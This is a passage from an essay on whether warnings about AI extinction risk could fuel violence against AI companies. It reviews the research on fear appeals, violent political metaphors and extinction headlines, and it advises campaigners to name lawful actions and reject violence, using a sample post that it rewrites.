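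The more serious problem arose inside the group in 2025, when the other co-founder reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence during a dispute, allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders, and disappeared. Callers told police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI, which led to the lockdown that November. Stop AI says it removed both founders that year after "provocative statements regarding violence", and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence in speech and action.

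One man's alleged threats can't establish that breaking the law peacefully leads to breaking it violently, and the man accused of the firebombing had not taken part in any of PauseAI's protests. Still, a group that treats some laws as worth breaking has to explain more carefully what it will not do. PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct* sets a simpler limit by requiring protesters to obey the law.

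### What experiments show about frightening messages

No published study appears to have tested whether warnings about AI change support for violence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) comes closer than most, but it measured concern about AI among people at a Harvard event, not their approval of violence. The best available evidence comes from research on health campaigns, political advertisements and news headlines.

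#### Fear and efficacy

Psychologists call a message that frightens people into protecting themselves a fear appeal. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people who receive one first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to them. They then judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can do it (self-efficacy).

If both threat and efficacy seem high, people try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. If the threat seems high but efficacy low, they try to control their fear instead. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists avoiding the message, rejecting it and playing down the threat as typical ways to do this.

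Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) supported the model. Strong fear appeals changed behavior most when paired with high-efficacy messages, and produced the most defensive responses when paired with low-efficacy ones.

A larger analysis supports only part of this. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) combined 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Fear appeals influenced people's behavior or intentions more when they included information that the recommended action works. Telling people they were capable of the action made no difference. Neither did telling them the action was ineffective, which some researchers had expected to backfire.

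Campaigners would therefore probably do better to add "calls from voters got the last bill through committee" to a warning than "calling takes two minutes". But the studies mostly concerned personal protection, such as vaccines and safe passwords. A vaccination directly protects the person who gets it, whereas one phone call about AI almost never decides anything.

The model also has little bearing on violence. It predicts that people who see no remedy will mostly stop listening, which is bad for a campaign but not dangerous. Attackers are unusual in believing that violence is the remedy. Evidence that a lawful remedy works might make violence seem less necessary to them, but nobody has tested this.

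#### Fighting words

Before the 2010 midterm elections, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe tested whether mild violent metaphors affect support for political violence. Participants read the text of campaign advertisements in which a candidate promised either to "fight hard" or to "work hard" for the economy. They then said whether they agreed with violent statements, such as one saying that the worst politicians should get a brick through the window. Between 5% and 14% agreed with each statement, according to Good Authority's *A surprising number of Americans endorse violence against the government. Here’s why* (2015).

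*Violent political rhetoric fuels violent attitudes* (Wadley, 2011) describes the three experiments, which had 412 adults, 512 adults, and 384 college students, respectively. In all three, violent wording increased support for violence among people who said they behaved aggressively in everyday life. In the second, though, the effect was significant only among aggressive young adults.

Kalmoe assigned participants to the two versions at random, so careless answers can't easily explain a difference between them. But the samples are small, and dividing 512 people by wording, aggression and age may leave only a few dozen in the group that matters most. The results also concern attitudes, and Kalmoe didn't test whether anyone became more likely to act.

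Newer experiments have found weaker effects. *A populist incitement?* (2026) tested attacks by populist politicians on their opponents in Argentina, Czechia, Germany and Italy. It found only marginal evidence that such attacks in general made the politicians' supporters more favorable to violence, but the increase was clearer when the attacks were uncivil.

Violent metaphors may also change who joins a campaign. Kalmoe (2017) found that such metaphors mobilized strong partisans with aggressive personalities but put off strong partisans who were not aggressive. A campaign that declares "war" on AI companies could therefore end up with a larger share of aggressive members.

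#### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its immediate harms, such as bias, or about its benefits, and the rest read nothing.

The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants always considered more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance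 after correction for multiple tests, and the third experiment didn't reproduce it.

These results are evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, but they don't address Weiss-Blatt's argument. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including support for AI regulation and willingness to sign a petition, but not support for violence.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on violence by giving everyone the same estimate of the danger, varying whether the message names a lawful remedy, and asking whether people approve of specific violent acts. It would have to be large. If 3% of people normally approve of such an act and a badly worded warning raises that to 4%, then to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, researchers would need about 5,300 people for each version of the message. Two versions would take about as many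 people as Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments combined.

### What can speakers do?

Until someone runs that experiment, advice on wording has to rely on indirect evidence. The ratings below indicate how well the evidence shows that a practice reduces support for violence, not whether it is a good idea for other reasons.

| Practice | Evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid violent metaphors | Moderate | Affects mainly aggressive people |
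| Name a lawful action that can work | Indirect | Requires a real opportunity to act |
| Blame decisions and incentives before people | Weak | Some decisions belong to one person |
| Avoid deadlines that leave no lawful option | Weak | Some speakers believe that time is very short |
| Reject violence and give reasons | Weak | One statement may persuade few people |
| Avoid publicizing attackers | Mixed | The public needs some facts about a crime |
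| State uncertainty | None | Listeners may hear "uncertain" as "unlikely" |

Naming a lawful action may also help people who feel ignored. Turner and colleagues found the clearest link between anger and support for violence among these people. In Kalmoe's surveys, people who most doubted that elections make the government pay attention were 12 percentage points more supportive of violence than those most confident that elections do. But a sham action could make people feel even more ignored.

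Blaming decisions before people seems sensible because, in a survey reported by Good Authority, many people supported aggression against whoever they thought was doing America the most harm. *Experiments reveal the psychological cost of insulting political rhetoric* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which blaming language made people feel that their core values were under attack. Neither result shows that naming a person makes anyone violent. A campaign about an executive's broken promise has to name the executive, but it can also say what the executive should do now.

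Most people who expect AI to cause extinction stick to peaceful methods, but a deadline could give the few who don't an excuse for violence. Abrams points out that democracy is slow, so some people who think the danger is immediate may feel they have to act on their own. Saying "we have two years to get a treaty" gives people something to do, while "we have two years left" can express the same forecast without suggesting any action. The second phrasing also makes the next warning harder to believe if the two years pass without a catastrophe.

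Condemning violence may do less than campaigners hope. In *Null Effects of Pro-Democracy Speeches by U.S. Republicans*, Wuttke, Sichart and Foos tested speeches that Arnold Schwarzenegger and Mitch McConnell gave after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The speeches did not measurably strengthen people's commitment to democratic norms. A rule against violence could still work better inside a group, where moderators can enforce it and newcomers can see that others follow it.

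Giving reasons for condemning violence matters because a bare condemnation can sound like public relations. PauseAI gives a practical reason in its protest rules, that violence is "the quickest way to undermine our message". In its statement on the attack, it adds a moral reason, that everyone deserves to be safe, including Altman. Giving both is better because an attack that seemed to work would undermine the practical reason, while the moral reason would still hold.

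The evidence on publicity is mixed. *The Mangione Effect* describes how admirers celebrated Luigi Mangione as a folk hero, and PsyPost's *The folk hero narrative surrounding Luigi Mangione increased Democrats' support for violence* reports that support for partisan violence rose among Democrats after his arrest. But *The July 2024 Trump assassination attempt was followed by lower in-group support* (2024) reports that such support fell among Republicans. Neither case separates the effect of the coverage from the effect of the event. Reporters can still describe a crime and the alleged motive without printing long extracts from a manifesto or repeating an admiring nickname.

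Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* also advises journalists, academics and policymakers to focus on the choices that companies, governments and the public make, rather than repeat companies' claims that AI is inevitable. A reporter who quotes an executive's prediction of job losses could ask what the company will do about them and which laws would change the outcome.

Companies can't solve the problem with wording alone. Lehane wants OpenAI to explain that AI will be "really good" for people and their families. But Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, says in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026) that many Americans doubt they will be among the winners, judging by the last 20 years of technology. A more cheerful message from a company is unlikely to change their minds. Veilleux-Lepage says technology executives too often treat regulation as a concession to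 extremists. An executive who says that AI might cause a catastrophe and then opposes outside oversight lends credibility to the claim that nobody will act.

### Rewriting an alarming message

Suppose a campaigner who sincerely believes that the danger is great drafts this post:

> There is a one-in-five chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. The CEOs know it and don't care if your children die. Congress belongs to them. Nobody is coming to save us. It's time to fight back.

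The campaigner could write this instead:

> I think there is a one-in-five chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. Nobody knows the real number, and many experts would give a lower one. Each AI company keeps going partly because it expects its rivals to. A national law would bind them all. The Senate will vote on such a law on May 12, and calls from voters helped get it this far. Please call your senators this week. Never threaten or hurt anyone over this. Doing so is wrong, and it wouldn't stop the other companies.

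Both versions give the same probability and the same ten-year period. The second adds, correctly, that experts disagree. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5%, with no ten-year limit.

Other changes remove claims the campaigner couldn't support. A campaigner can't know that every chief executive is indifferent to children's deaths, but can observe that companies are competing. The claim that "Congress belongs to them" would be hard to reconcile with an upcoming vote. The revision also replaces "fight back" with "call your senators" so that readers aren't left to decide what fighting means.

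The vote is invented for this example. A campaigner with no vote to mention could ask readers to question a candidate at a public meeting or join a lawful group. Campaigners should say that calls have worked only if that is true. A very short post could include just the first sentence, the date of the vote and the request to call, with the rest on a linked page.

### Would calmer warnings mislead people?

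Some campaigners will object that people ignore quiet warnings. If AI really might kill everyone soon, gentle language could leave the public complacent, which could lead to far more deaths than an isolated attack. Companies could also use the fear of violence to pressure critics into sounding less worried than they are.

The Tech Policy Press article argues that discussion of AI should be based on "facts and not fear", but facts can be frightening. It cites Altman's testimony that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" as an example of apocalyptic rhetoric. That statement is mild and conditional, and Altman made it to senators who could help regulate his company. If it is too alarming, hardly any honest warning would be acceptable. The article also says that AI leaders must be open about risks, so its main objection may be to exaggeration.

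People can follow the practices above without lowering their estimates of the risk or leaving out the word "extinction". The rewritten post is just as frightening about the danger, but less so about other people's motives and the chance of lawful change, because the author claimed to know more about those in the first draft than they did.

The conflict is harder to avoid for someone who believes that lawful efforts will probably fail. That person shouldn't pretend to be hopeful. But a lawful campaign with a 5% chance of success may still be the best option available, and its poor odds are not evidence that violence is more likely to work. In his 2026 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an extreme warning but argues that only law can prevent extinction and that private attacks would achieve nothing.

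Some readers will remember the warning and forget the argument. Campaigners can reduce that risk by repeating the argument whenever they repeat the warning, and by talking to people on their forums who seem to have given up. They can't eliminate the risk, and staying silent wouldn't eliminate it either, because AI companies would still publish their own warnings.
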